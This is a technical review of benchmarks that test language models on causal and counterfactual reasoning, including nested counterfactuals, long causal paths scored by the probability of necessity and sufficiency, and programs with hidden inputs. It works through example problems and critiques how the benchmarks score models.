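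Trune occurred, so Ziklo or Blaf must have occurred. Ziklo occurs only when Blaf does, so Blaf occurred in either case. Without Ziklo, Blaf would still have occurred, and Blaf is enough for Trune, which leads to Vork and Lumbo, so the answer is yes. Without the observation that Trune occurred, the best answer would have been "with 20% probability", so this question needs abduction, the step that Vashishtha and colleagues found missing from many earlier tests.

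Dai and colleagues consider the question ambiguous, partly because "Blaf causes Ziklo" leaves open whether the link is deterministic. If Ziklo could also occur without Blaf, Ziklo alone might have caused Trune, and the answer would be uncertain. CounterBench's instruction to assume no unmentioned factors seems to rule out that possibility, but a model that interprets "causes" in its everyday sense could reasonably treat the answer as uncertain.

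A model can also answer this question correctly by a faulty method. If it carries Trune over into the altered case, Vork and Lumbo follow and the answer is again yes. The same mistake gives the wrong answer on a plain chain, X → M → Y. Suppose M occurred and the question is whether Y would occur without X. M occurred only because X did, so neither M nor Y would occur without X, but a model that carries M over would answer yes.

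Chen and colleagues' notation for conditional questions makes this harder to interpret. They write the condition as Z_x(u) = z, which places the observation in the altered case instead of the actual one. The two readings agree for a fact that the change can't affect, such as V1 in the template, but they can differ for a fact downstream of the change. On the chain above, the notation would require M to occur without X, which is impossible.

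With probabilities, both readings can make sense and still give different numbers. Dai and colleagues describe a system of four yes/no variables in which X1 affects X0, X0 affects X2, and X3 affects all the others. Their figures can be used to calculate the probability that X2 = 1 after an intervention sets X1 to 1. It is about 12% among cases where X0 is 0 after the intervention, and about 19% among cases where X0 was 0 before it.

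Dai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without its long reasoning mode. On counterfactual probabilities, it answered 44.0% of questions correctly when the hypothetical change could not affect any of the observed facts, and 12.1% otherwise. Guessing contributes little to either score because the answers are numbers. In the easier group, the solver can use the observed facts to update the probabilities and then apply the change, without working out how those facts would have changed.

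A worked example in the CoIn prompt shows how easy it is to write this kind of question incorrectly. Its rules are that Pexu causes Kraz and that Hwax requires Pexu without Kraz. If the rules are deterministic, Hwax can never occur, yet the example includes an observation of Hwax. A model that performed abduction strictly would find no case that fits both the rules and the observation.

### What a common cause adds

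When researchers estimate an effect from data, they have to adjust for common causes, which can produce a correlation between two variables that don't affect each other. Chen and colleagues present CounterBench's backdoor questions as a test of whether models can distinguish real effects from such correlations. But the questions give the model deterministic rules instead of data, so there is no misleading correlation to adjust for.

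Suppose V1 is a common cause of X and Y: V1 causes X, and either V1 or X is enough to cause Y. If X occurred, would Y have occurred without it? Yes, because V1 must have occurred too, and V1 is enough for Y. A solver who reasons backwards from "not X" to "not V1" would answer no. That inference would be sound for an observation that X was absent, but an intervention on X removes V1's influence on X without changing V1.

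This mistake could explain the low backdoor scores, but Chen and colleagues' error analysis pools the question types, so it can't confirm this. CausalCoT may also be poorly suited to these questions. The model has to derive a formula for the effect, which may lead it to look for an adjustment that the question doesn't need. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on basic questions rose from 50.4% with standard prompting to 80.8% with CausalCoT, but only from 60.5% to 63.5% on backdoor questions.

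The printed backdoor template would not reveal the mistake. In it, V1 causes X, and the only path to Y has a later link that requires X. Chen and colleagues print the template's rules but not its question. If the question is whether Y would occur without X, the answer is no whether or not the solver also removes V1.

### Formal nested questions in newer tests

Dai and colleagues' UniCo test includes nested counterfactuals in the formal sense. It covers 18 types of question about systems of three to ten variables, which usually require calculating a probability or a difference between probabilities. The table compares questions about the effect of changing one variable, changing two jointly, and changing one among cases with a given observed fact. The last column gives the two nested types, natural direct and natural indirect effects. An indirect effect is the part of an effect that passes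 through a mediator.

| Model | One change | Joint | Conditional | Nested (direct, indirect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 13.2%, 7.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.9% | 38.5% | 21.6% | 25.9%, 18.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 44.8% | 43.9% | 28.1% | 26.9%, 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.0% | 55.0% | 42.0% | 52.0%, 35.0% |

All four models answered questions that change two variables about as accurately as questions that change one. Conditional questions were much harder, as they were for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on CounterBench. Formally nested questions were also harder for the three open models, which suggests that the similar scores for nested and basic questions in CounterBench would not hold for formally nested ones.

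The results for GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, are less clear. Dai and colleagues gave it only 100 questions of each type, so the six-point gap in accuracy between questions about one change and questions about natural direct effects is less than one standard error. The 23-point gap between questions about one change and questions about indirect effects is more than three standard errors.

It is unclear which of the two nested types is harder. A separate breakdown of Qwen3-8B's scores in the same paper implies about 7% for direct effects and 13% for indirect ones, the reverse of the main results. One of the tables probably has its labels swapped, but both scores are low either way.

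Nested questions also need more arithmetic. With a yes/no mediator and no common causes, calculating a natural direct effect requires four probabilities of the outcome and two weights, while the effect of a single change can be found with one subtraction. Lower accuracy could therefore reflect the length of the calculation as much as the need to keep two cases separate. The nested questions were otherwise not unusually difficult, since in about nine out of ten the mediator and the outcome had no common cause to complicate the calculation.

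Much of the gap in small models seems to come from not knowing the method. After Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 66,603 UniCo examples, it scored 50.7% and 42.7% on the two nested types, higher than its 34.7% on ordinary counterfactual probabilities.

Tests on older models can fail to measure how much nesting lowers accuracy. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested five small models from 2024 on CLadder and scored only the first word of each reply, so the models could not reason in writing before answering. The models averaged 72.0% on the effect of a single change, but only 54.3% on natural direct effects and 52.2% on natural indirect effects. When Yu and Zhou replaced familiar names such as "smoking" with symbols, the three scores fell to 61.3%, 51.3% and 49.0%. The models were close to chance on nested questions under both wordings, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

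### Nested "if" sentences

Ordinary language has its own kind of nesting, in which one "if" sentence contains another. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on sentences of this kind. One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Vann McGee, concerns a tournament with three possible winners:

1. If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.
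2. The Warriors won't win.
3. Therefore, if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

The argument appears to have the form "if p then q; p; therefore q", yet its premises can be likely while its conclusion is unlikely. Suppose the Lakers have an 80% chance of winning, the Warriors 18% and the Celtics 2%. The first premise is certain, because only three teams are left, and the second is 82% likely. But if the Lakers don't win, the Warriors probably will, and the Celtics' chance is only 2 in 20, or 10%.

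The argument goes wrong because the inner "if" depends on the outer one. In the first sentence, "if the Lakers don't win" applies only to cases where the Warriors have lost, but the conclusion drops that restriction. A reader who keeps both suppositions together, as "if neither the Warriors nor the Lakers win", would not make the mistake.

Holliday and colleagues asked models whether the conclusion must be likely when the first premise is certain and the second is likely. Without a chain of thought, the models that did best on uncontroversial inferences all accepted the argument. Writing out their reasoning helped substantially, but most of the best models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still accepted it at high rates. Both of those models have long since been superseded.

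Holliday and colleagues did not test human subjects, so the comparison with people rests on judgements that philosophers have reported. Philosophers also disagree about whether the argument is invalid or whether the meaning of the "if" sentence shifts partway through. The sentences are about what to believe on learning who has lost and involve no intervention on a cause, so the result is only indirect evidence about causal questions. Still, it suggests that a model may understand each supposition separately but drop the outer one when it evaluates the inner one, an error that tests of causal nesting could look for directly.

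## Longer paths between cause and effect

CounterBench's scores don't show the effect of longer paths separately from the effect of extra variables. Maasch and colleagues avoided this problem by describing one system of eight variables and asking about pairs of variables at different distances from each other. The model gets the same description each time, so only the path length changes between questions.

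### A party with eight guests

The system is a word problem about a party where the host hands out candies. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least seven. Every other guest is happy with at least seven candies, or if at least one of these guests is happy:

- **Ara and Becca:** Xinyu
- **Celine:** Xinyu, Ara or Becca
- **Daphne:** Celine
- **Emma:** Daphne
- **Fox:** Daphne or Emma
- **Yasmin:** Emma or Fox

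The prompt gives the number of candies each guest received, followed by a question about whether one guest is happy. A counterfactual version adds a supposition, such as that Xinyu is unhappy however many candies she receives, and repeats the question.

Xinyu's mood can affect Yasmin's only through Celine and then Daphne. The shortest path from Xinyu to Yasmin has four links (Xinyu → Celine → Daphne → Emma → Yasmin). All six other guests are mediators.

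### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

Maasch and colleagues did not score models by their share of correct answers. They used the answers to estimate a causal quantity, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), and compared the estimate with the true value. The PNS is the probability that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it:

PNS = P(Y_x = 1 and Y_x′ = 0)

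Here x means the cause is present, and x′ means it is absent. At the party, the PNS for Xinyu and Yasmin is the share of candy allocations in which Xinyu's mood determines Yasmin's.

Pearl defined the PNS along with two narrower quantities. The probability of necessity (PN) concerns cases where the cause and the effect both occurred, and is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns cases where neither occurred, and is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect. Weighting each by how common its cases are gives the PNS:

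PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS

Researchers usually can't observe the PNS directly, because it compares two versions of the same case. It becomes a simple subtraction if the cause never prevents the effect. The effect then occurs either always, never, or only with the cause. Imposing the cause produces the effect in the "always" and "only with the cause" cases, while removing the cause leaves it in the "always" cases alone. The difference is the PNS:

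PNS = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

The party meets the condition, since one guest's happiness never makes another guest unhappy.

### Why it multiplies along a chain

A smaller party has the chain Ann → Ben → Cat → Dan. Ben, Cat and Dan are each happy if the guest before them is happy or if they get enough candies themselves. The chance of getting enough candies is 20% for Ben, 50% for Cat and 40% for Dan, independently of one another.

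Ann's mood determines Ben's whenever Ben doesn't have enough candies, which is 80% of the time. In the same way, Ben's mood determines Cat's 50% of the time, and Cat's determines Dan's 60% of the time. Ann's mood determines Dan's only when each person's mood determines the next person's, so the PNS for Ann and Dan is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%.

The subtraction gives the same result. If Ann is happy, Dan is certainly happy too. If Ann is unhappy, Dan is unhappy only when all three others lack candies, which happens 24% of the time, so he is happy 76% of the time. The difference is 100% − 76% = 24%.

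Maasch and colleagues proved that the PNS also multiplies in graphs with branches, as long as the graph divides at variables that every path from cause to effect passes through. They assume that the cause never prevents the effect and that there are no hidden common causes. In their party example, every path passes through Celine and Daphne, so the PNS for Xinyu and Yasmin is the product of the PNS for Xinyu and Celine, for Celine and Daphne, and for Daphne and Yasmin.

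The rule fails when a path bypasses the middle of the chain. Suppose Dan is also happy whenever Ann is, and Ann is happy half the time. Cat's mood now determines Dan's only when Ann is unhappy and Dan lacks candies, which happens 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time. The product falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12%, but the true PNS for Ann and Dan is still 24%.

### From yes/no answers to 1,000 estimates

For each pair of guests, Maasch and colleagues drew 1,000 random candy allocations and wrote two questions about each. One asked whether the second guest was happy, given the candies. The other asked the same thing but supposed a mood for the first guest. In the examples they print, the supposed mood is always the opposite of the actual one, so the two answers together cover both of the first guest's possible moods.

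They sampled five replies to each question, or 10,000 replies per pair, and used another language model, Llama 3, to convert each reply to true or false. For each estimate, they picked one of the five replies to every question at random and calculated the PNS from those 2,000 answers. They did this 1,000 times.

All of these estimates reuse the same 10,000 replies about the same party, so their spread shows how much a model's answers vary across repeats of the same questions, but not how much the results would vary on a different problem.

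Maasch and colleagues measure relative error, which is the gap between the estimate and the true value, divided by the true value. They call a model's reasoning about a quantity externally valid if at least 90% of the 1,000 estimates are within 10% of the true value. They call it internally consistent if estimates of quantities that should be equal meet the same standard when compared with each other.

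A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a model's answers about Ann's party imply the correct 80%, 50% and 60% for the three links but only 10% for Ann and Dan. These answers are inconsistent, because the three links multiply to 24%. Another model's answers might imply 100%, 50% and 60% for the links and 30% for Ann and Dan. These answers are consistent, since 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, but the true value for Ann and Dan is 24%.

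### What happened as the path grew

Maasch and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024: four versions of Llama, the small model Phi-3-Mini, GPT-4o, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1. They also gave four of these models, including GPT-4o and o1, a prompt with two worked examples to elicit a chain of thought.

Mean relative error rose steadily with the length of the shortest path and with the number of mediators for every model except o1 and GPT-4o with a chain of thought. GPT-4o's error with a chain of thought was more than ten times higher at six mediators than at three, though it did not rise at every step. Only o1 was valid and consistent throughout. For the longest path, from Xinyu to Yasmin, no other model produced an estimate within 10% of the truth, with or without a chain of thought.

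Without the worked examples, no more than 3% of GPT-4o's estimates were valid for any quantity. With them, an average of over 77% were valid for the shorter paths, and over 95% were valid when Maasch and colleagues multiplied its estimates for shorter paths to get the PNS for Xinyu and Yasmin. But when it was asked directly about Xinyu and Yasmin, none of its estimates were valid. Maasch and colleagues compare this to a student who passes a quiz mostly from memory and doesn't recognize the same problem in another form.

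### How much of the rise is arithmetic

Part of the rise in error comes from dividing by the true PNS, which shrinks as the path grows. If every number of candies from 1 to 10 is equally likely, a guest gets at least seven 40% of the time. The cause then decides the effect only if all the mediators and the affected guest fall short, so the PNS is 0.6 multiplied by itself once for each of them:

| Cause and effect | Links on shortest path | Mediators | True PNS |
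|---|---|---|---|
| Celine, Daphne | 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Xinyu, Celine | 1 | 2 | 21.6% |
| Daphne, Yasmin | 2 | 2 | 21.6% |
| Xinyu, Daphne | 2 | 3 | 13.0% |
| Celine, Yasmin | 3 | 3 | 13.0% |
| Xinyu, Yasmin | 4 | 6 | 2.8% |

In 1,000 allocations, Celine's mood determines Daphne's about 600 times, so an estimate can be off by 60 cases and still count as valid. Xinyu's mood determines Yasmin's only about 28 times, so the net error can be no more than about three cases. A model that always answered that Yasmin was happy would get 98.6% of those questions right, but its estimated PNS would be zero and its relative error 100%.

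The relative error is therefore a poor measure of how often a model answers long-path questions incorrectly. The same effect could explain some of GPT-4o's apparent inconsistency, because the estimates for shorter paths can include many more wrong answers before their product becomes inaccurate. It also makes o1's result impressive, since a valid estimate for the longest path requires almost no net error in 2,000 answers.

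The true PNS is 4.6 times as large with three mediators as with six. If GPT-4o had made the same net number of mistakes in both cases, its relative error would have been 4.6 times as large with six mediators as with three. The relative error was more than ten times as large, so by this calculation the net number of mistakes at least doubled.

That conclusion depends on the 40% figure. Maasch and colleagues give the chance of getting enough candies as 70%, which would make the true PNS 37 times as large with three mediators as with six, more than enough to explain a tenfold rise. But 70% is hard to reconcile with their six printed test allocations, in which only 16 of the 48 amounts are seven or more. A 70% chance would also make the PNS for the longest path about 1 in 4,600, too small to measure with 1,000 allocations.

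The trend in the table comes from only six pairs of guests, and only one of those pairs has six mediators. Maasch and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of their method on one simple problem, and they recommend harder problems for future tests. They have published a generator that makes such problems with larger graphs and can also replace the candies with themes that require no comparison of numbers.

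### Where the answers went wrong

The mistakes printed in the paper are better evidence that long paths cause trouble. In one, GPT-4o correctly concludes that Celine is happy, but then says Daphne is unhappy because she has only five candies, even though Celine's happiness is enough to make Daphne happy. It then concludes that Emma, Fox and Yasmin are unhappy too. Maasch and colleagues saw this mistake several times. The mistake is in a single link, from Celine to Daphne, but it shows up in the answer about Yasmin because the path to her passes through that link.

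In another reply, GPT-4o works backwards from Yasmin to Celine and stops there, stating without explanation that Celine is unhappy. Actually, Becca's eight candies make her happy, which makes Celine happy too. In a third reply, GPT-4o leaves out that Fox can make Yasmin happy. Llama 2 makes a more basic error, unrelated to the path, when it writes that Celine needed at least seven candies "but got only 10".

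The prompts may have made long paths harder than necessary. Every printed question ends with an instruction to be as concise as possible, which discourages a general model from writing out each step. A reasoning model such as o1 can still work through the steps before it writes its short answer. Both worked examples in the chain-of-thought prompt use questions about Becca, who is one link from Xinyu, so neither shows how to follow a longer path.

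### The earlier version of the test

González and Nori (2024) introduced the method of estimating causal probabilities from yes/no answers in *Does Reasoning Emerge?* They tested GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on three problems of increasing difficulty, using PN and PS instead of the combined PNS.

Their easiest problem concerns how divisibility by 3 affects divisibility by 6 for the numbers 1 to 400. If a number divisible by 6 were not divisible by 3, it would no longer be divisible by 6, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1. About half of the numbers not divisible by 3 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were divisible by 3, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is about 0.5. GPT-4's answers implied a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505.

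The second problem asks whether the sum of three whole numbers is even. The third is an earlier candy party problem, in which the party is happy if all three people get equal shares, or if the host gets the most and the two guests get equal amounts. Only GPT-4's estimates on the divisibility problem overlapped with the true values for both PN and PS. The problems differ in their arithmetic and rules as well as their graphs, so the results don't isolate the effect of path length.

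González and Nori also showed how sensitive such estimates are to a few wrong answers. They took the correct counterfactual answers to the divisibility problem and randomly reversed 5% of them. The estimated PN fell from 1 to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The formula they used explains why:

PN = [P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y)

In this problem, every number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 3, so P(y) and P(x, y) are equal, at 66/400, or 16.5%. The correct value of P(y | do(x′)) is zero. Reversing 5% of the answers raises the estimate to about 5%, which gives a probability of (16.5 − 5)/16.5 = 0.70. Reversing 20% gives a negative probability, which is impossible.

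Mistakes can also cancel out in an average and make a model look better than it is. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) therefore counts how often a model misjudges necessity or sufficiency in individual cases. When *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) measured these error rates on 50 examples based on school mathematics problems, o1 again did best. The comparison doesn't sort the problems by path length.

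### Causal chains in stories

The order in which events appear in a story can matter more than the length of the causal chain. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used language models to write about 2,500 short stories around causal chains of different lengths, then asked models whether one event in a story caused another. Researchers who saw only the stories recovered the correct chain in 98 of 100 random samples, so the stories were clear enough to answer from.

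GPT-4o did very well when a story mentioned causes before their effects, but much worse when the order was reversed. One such reversed story begins with a charity fundraiser, then moves back to the wine tasting that made it possible, and then to the art exhibition that led to the wine tasting. Accuracy on these stories tended to fall further as the causal chains got longer.

The same thing happened when a story contradicted common knowledge, such as one in which lack of sleep makes someone happier. GPT-4o often answered according to what usually happens, especially in longer stories. Asking for a chain of thought didn't solve either problem.

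Yamin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on shortcuts, such as treating the first event mentioned in a story as the cause. In a story told in causal order, this shortcut gives the right answer however long the chain is, so the high scores on those stories don't show that GPT-4o can follow a long path.

The number of events in a story is also only a rough measure of path length. Two events picked at random from a chain of four are 1.7 links apart on average, compared with 4.3 in a chain of twelve. But a twelve-event story also has more text, so the decline in accuracy could come from the longer path, the longer text or both.

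Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the whole causal graph of a story, then took the answers directly from that graph. Accuracy was often high, even for long chains and reversed stories. GPT-4o could evidently find the individual links in a long story, but this method did not require it to follow the path from cause to effect. When Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o both the story and the graph it had written and asked it to answer, the improvement on reversed stories disappeared.

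### Causal chains about the climate

The party and the stories include every link between cause and effect. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) instead gave nine models only a cause and an effect, taken from online arguments about climate change, and asked for the steps between them. One chain from "rich countries" to "climate change" passes through waste, methane from landfills and the build-up of greenhouse gases.

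The models produced more than 16,000 chains. Allein and colleagues then asked the models whether each event caused the next, and whether the next event caused the one before. A link passed if the answer was yes to the first question and no to the second. The researchers expected a smaller share of links to pass in longer chains, but the direction and strength of the relationship varied by model.

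This measure does not automatically penalize longer chains, because it is the share of links that pass, not whether the whole chain passes. The models also set the length of each chain. Adding a step may replace one doubtful link with two obvious ones, so a longer chain can be easier to defend.

However, the models' judgements are a weak standard. They accepted about half of the reversed links as causal. Some of these may be correct, since causation can run both ways, as when warming melts ice and melting ice causes warming. In a separate check of 36 chains, the models and human judges disagreed on half, and the human judges agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

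In *ClimateCause*, some of the same researchers later tested GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026). They gave it causal graphs based on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked which events belonged to a chain of at least three. Averaged over nine runs, GPT-5.1 found 93% of the events that did, but only 56% of the events it named were correct. For 23 statements whose graphs contained no chain, it named just one or two events as members in at least one run, though a chain requires three. The newer model thus still had trouble recognizing chains, but the test doesn't compare short chains with long ones.

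### Training on short chains and testing on long ones

If models do poorly on long causal chains because their training data contained few of them, training on short chains should help only with short chains. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, using a language model with only 67 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it from scratch, so it could not have learned about causation from other data.

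The training examples state a few links and ask about a pair of variables, such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3?" They are meant to teach transitivity, the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. This rule can fail when effects cancel. In the earlier example of the lamp with two switches, the first switch moves the second and the second affects the lamp, yet moving the first leaves the lamp dark. Vashishtha and colleagues assume that no such cancellation occurs.

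The model was trained on chains of three to six variables. It also did well on test chains of seven to fifteen variables, so something it learned carried over to longer chains, including some more than twice as long as any in its training.

The model's learning depended on how varied its training examples were. A model trained only on straight chains handled longer straight chains but failed when the graph branched or some arrows pointed the other way. On a straight chain described in order, the variable mentioned first is always the cause, so a model can answer correctly at any length without combining any links. Yamin and colleagues found the same shortcut in GPT-4o.

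Reversed arrows make the shortcut unreliable, because in X → Y ← Z, X comes before Z but does not cause it. When Vashishtha and colleagues included such chains in the training, the model also did well on branching graphs and on chains described entirely in reverse. The model still only has to say whether a causal path exists. Working out Yasmin's mood in the party problem also requires applying a rule and comparing numbers at each step, so a model that handles transitivity may still get it wrong.

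## Hidden variables, nested branches and loops

In CounterBench and the candy party, the prompt contains nearly everything relevant to the answer, so the model has to work out consequences but rarely has to infer unstated facts about the situation. In October 2025, Vashishtha and colleagues argued that such tests miss what is distinctive about counterfactual reasoning, and they built a test from short programs with hidden inputs.

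### Does full information remove abduction?

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A counterfactual query normally starts with abduction, because some of the case's relevant factors are unobserved.
2. If the question already states every factor that matters, abduction has nothing to work out.
3. Many tests of counterfactual reasoning do state every factor. Vashishtha and colleagues count CounterBench among them.
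4. The solver can therefore change the stated value and compute forward, exactly as for an intervention.
5. A high score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model can perform abduction.

Some questions are worded as counterfactuals but don't require the model to infer any hidden variables. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) includes an extreme example, in which GPT-4 does arithmetic in base 9. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. Nothing about the base-10 case is hidden, so the model has nothing to infer from it.

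The third premise does not hold for all of CounterBench. The question about Blaf and Ziklo, for example, required abduction.

The fourth premise depends on how "counterfactual" is defined. The notation Y_x(u), which also appears in *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025), takes the outside factors u as given. By this definition, a question that states every outside factor is still counterfactual, but its abduction step is trivial. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, because the question doesn't test abduction whether or not it is called counterfactual.

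Besides abduction, a model must also recognize that the premise has changed and reason coherently under the new one, as *Better Think Thrice* (2026) points out. A model that says the standby light stays on after the switch is turned on has failed at this, even if the question stated that the machine had power.

Models can also do badly on tests that give them full information. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, ran CounterBench on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a prompt that asked for a one-word answer. All scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is chance level. The prompt probably explains much of this, since DeepSeek-V3, a far older model, scored over 90% with CoIn.

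Even allowing for these replies, a model's score on a fully stated test is weak evidence about its ability to do abduction. Only experiments can show how much abduction adds to the difficulty.

### The same program with its value hidden or revealed

Vashishtha and colleagues use each program in two kinds of prompt. The counterfactual prompt shows the program, one input x and the resulting output, but hides another input, r. The question is what the output could have been with a different x and the same r. The interventional prompt uses the same program and question but reveals r.

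One of their sample programs draws r as a whole number from 2 to 8 and then follows these rules:

- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, the result is x + r.
- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, the result is r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, the result is r − x.

Suppose the program returned 19 for x = 16. Multiplying 16 by 5 or more gives at least 80, so the program must have added r to 16, which means r = 3. With x = 10, the result would have been 3 − 10 = −7. If the prompt had included r = 3, the task would have required only the subtraction.

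Many of the programs return only the remainder after a division, so several values of r can fit the same observation. If the sample program returned its result modulo 4 (the remainder after dividing by 4) and the output for x = 16 was 0, r could be 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, because adding 4 to 16 gives 20, which is divisible by 4, as is any multiple of 16. With x = 10, the results before taking the remainder would be −6, −5, −4, −3 and −2. Python, the language used here, gives their remainders as 2, 3, 0, 1 and 2, so the question would have four valid answers.

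Those four are also the only possible remainders, so a model that ignored the observation and listed 0, 1, 2 and 3 would get full marks without any abduction. If the output had been 3, however, only r = 3 would fit, and the single valid answer would be 1. How much a question tests abduction can therefore depend on which output the prompt reports.

Vashishtha and colleagues score the replies in two ways. Exact match requires the complete set of valid answers and nothing else. F1, the combination of precision and recall described earlier, gives credit for part of the set. A model that gave only one of the four valid answers above would have 100% precision and 25% recall, for an F1 of 40%, but would get no credit under exact match.

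This complicates the comparison because only one answer is possible once the prompt reveals r. When r is hidden, the model must also perform abduction and often list every possibility. It could do the abduction well and still lose marks on the listing.

### How far accuracy fell

According to Vashishtha and colleagues, accuracy fell by 25–40% from the interventional to the counterfactual versions for models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025. The programs come in four groups of about 500 questions each. Simple branches have at most one "if" inside another, and deeper branches have more levels. The third group has three hidden inputs, and the fourth has loops, which repeat a block of instructions. These are the exact-match scores on the counterfactual versions, with F1 in brackets:

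| Model | Simple branches | Deeper branches | Three hidden inputs | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2% (91.1%) | 90.2% (95.9%) | 42.3% (51.9%) | 74.4% (84.6%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1% (86.0%) | 77.9% (89.7%) | 47.9% (57.1%) | 63.1% (69.7%) |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% (73.5%) | 73.0% (85.1%) | 41.3% (44.7%) | 58.5% (63.2%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% (79.1%) | 59.0% (81.3%) | 58.8% (63.5%) | 46.9% (53.0%) |
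| GPT-4o | 25.6% (50.6%) | 32.9% (62.6%) | 41.7% (44.8%) | 4.4% (10.5%) |

Vashishtha and colleagues class the top three as reasoning models, and report that reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on the interventional versions. If o4-mini scored about 100% there, hiding the inputs lowered its accuracy by roughly 24 points on simple branches, 10 on deeper ones, 58 with three hidden inputs and 26 with loops, which is too wide a range to summarize in one figure.

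Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring method. On simple branches, o4-mini fell 24 points short of full marks under exact match but only 9 under F1. Much of the exact-match shortfall came from lists that missed items or included extra ones, rather than from entirely wrong answers.

### Word problems with one answer

A second set of pairs avoids the problem with lists because every question has a single answer. Vashishtha and colleagues wrote school-style math word problems, each with a hidden cost or quantity. In one, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, gets 14% off the trays, and pays an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, and the task is to find the cost of 11.

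Six trays at $68 each cost $408, or $350.88 after the discount. The remaining $3.00 is the fee for six trays, or $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays cost $643.28 after the discount, plus $5.50 in fees, for a total of $648.78. The interventional version states the $0.50 fee.

All eight models tested were less accurate when the prompt hid the fee or its equivalent, even though the answer was unique. The drops ranged from 7 to 25 points. GPT-4o fell from 93.1% to 68.6%, Llama-3.3-70B from 95.1% to 82.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 79.7% to 73.1%.

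But hiding a value also makes the calculation longer. As a rough check, suppose that it doubles the work, and that each half is as reliable as the whole interventional calculation. GPT-4o would then get 0.931 × 0.931 = 87% right, but it actually got 68.6%. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B also scored below their estimates. The other five models scored above theirs, so the extra arithmetic could explain their entire drop.

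Ravi's problem also has a shortcut. Every cost in it is proportional to the number of trays, so a solver can divide $353.88 by 6 and multiply by 11, which gives $648.78 without finding the fee at all. Miller and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose an outcome y depends on x and a hidden factor u, and that for any given x each outcome comes from only one value of u. The counterfactual outcome is then a function of the observed values and the new x. If y = βx + u, for example, changing x to x′ gives

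y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

and u has disappeared. Small models that they trained on such problems learned to predict y′ accurately. Abduction may therefore be much easier when the outcome identifies the hidden factor than when several possibilities remain, as they do in the programs that return remainders.

### Why deeper branches did not lower most scores

Most models did better on deeper branches than on simple ones, although the deeper branches should have been harder. Of the 11 models that Vashishtha and colleagues tested without giving them special training, ten had a higher exact-match score on the deeper branches, and all 11 had a higher F1. Claude 4 Sonnet's exact-match score was 1.6 points lower on the deeper branches, a difference of about half a standard error.

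Shorter lists of valid answers could explain this. A model that always gives one valid answer has an F1 of 100% if there is only one, 67% if there are two and 40% if there are four. If the deeper programs had fewer valid answers, both measures would rise without an improvement in reasoning.

Vashishtha and colleagues don't report how many valid answers the questions have. The best available clue is the gap between F1 and exact match, which grows when replies are partly right. For o4-mini, the gap shrinks from 15 points on simple branches to 6 on deeper ones, as one would expect if the deeper questions had fewer valid answers. But for GPT-4o, it grows from 25 points to 30. The number of valid answers may be part of the explanation, but we can't tell from these scores.

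Another possible reason is that each run of a program takes only one route through its branches, so adding branches lengthens the program much more than it lengthens the run. The deeper program printed in the paper has four nested "if" tests and five possible routes. If r is 9 or less, the program skips the inner three tests and goes straight to a formula. On one of the other routes, the formula doesn't contain r, so a solver who knows the program took this route doesn't need the exact value of r.

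Branches can help with abduction. In the sample program, where r ranges from 2 to 8, an input of 16 gives results of 18 to 20 on one branch and 80 to 128 on the other, so the output shows which branch the program took.

Chance differences between the programs are also hard to rule out. O4-mini's 14-point rise is about six standard errors when calculated from the number of questions. But the researchers generated each group from only three or four templates, so one unusually easy template could shift the whole group's score. Unlike o4-mini, five of the six small models that the researchers had trained on simple branches scored lower on the deeper programs.

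### Several hidden inputs

With three hidden inputs, o4-mini's exact-match score was 34 points lower than on simple branches and GPT-4o's was 16 points higher, which left both at about 42%. GPT-4o's F1 score fell by 6 points, however, so these questions probably weren't easier for it. Its exact-match and F1 scores are only 3 points apart here, which suggests that most of the questions have one listed answer, and a single answer is easier to match exactly than a list.

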